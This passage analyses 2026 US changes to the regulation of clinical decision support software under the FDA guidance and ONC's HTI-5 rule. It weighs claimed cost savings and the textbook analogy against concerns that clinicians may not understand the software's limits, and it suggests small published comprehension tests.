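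Supporters can also argue that much of this software resembles a textbook. The exempt examples include vaccination reminders, drug interaction lists and treatment options from published guidelines. Publishers don't have to prove that doctors understand the limits of a dosing table. User studies can also keep useful products off the market, as the naloxone manufacturers complained.

Another argument is savings, which the US health department estimates at more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs under HTI-5. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed several of the changes. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the disclosures about decision aids cost. ONC assumes that developers will invest what they save rather than lower their prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements,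 Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals may therefore have to pay for checking the software without getting it at a lower price.

Opponents can reply that a textbook does not produce an answer for a particular patient. The exemption assumes that a doctor will review the basis for a recommendation, but developers do not routinely have to show that doctors do. A maker could describe its validation data correctly, label the calculator "adults only", and sell it to hospitals without testing whether doctors understand the restriction.

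Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the FDA to revise policy this much without seeking public comment. According to the National Law Review, the agency had rejected a petition against its 2022 guidance only a year earlier, and defended some of the positions it has now relaxed. A comment period would have given hospitals and researchers a chance to submit evidence on whether doctors review the advice they receive, though the lack of one does not make the new policy wrong.

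The two sides disagree mostly about authorisation before sale, but understanding can be tested separately. A developer could ask 17 clinicians what its calculator is for and publish the questions and answers without waiting for the FDA. A test that small could not prove that nearly everyone understands the restriction, but it would probably expose a common misunderstanding and might take only a few days. Delay is a strong argument against a long review of low-risk software, but a much weaker one against a test like this.
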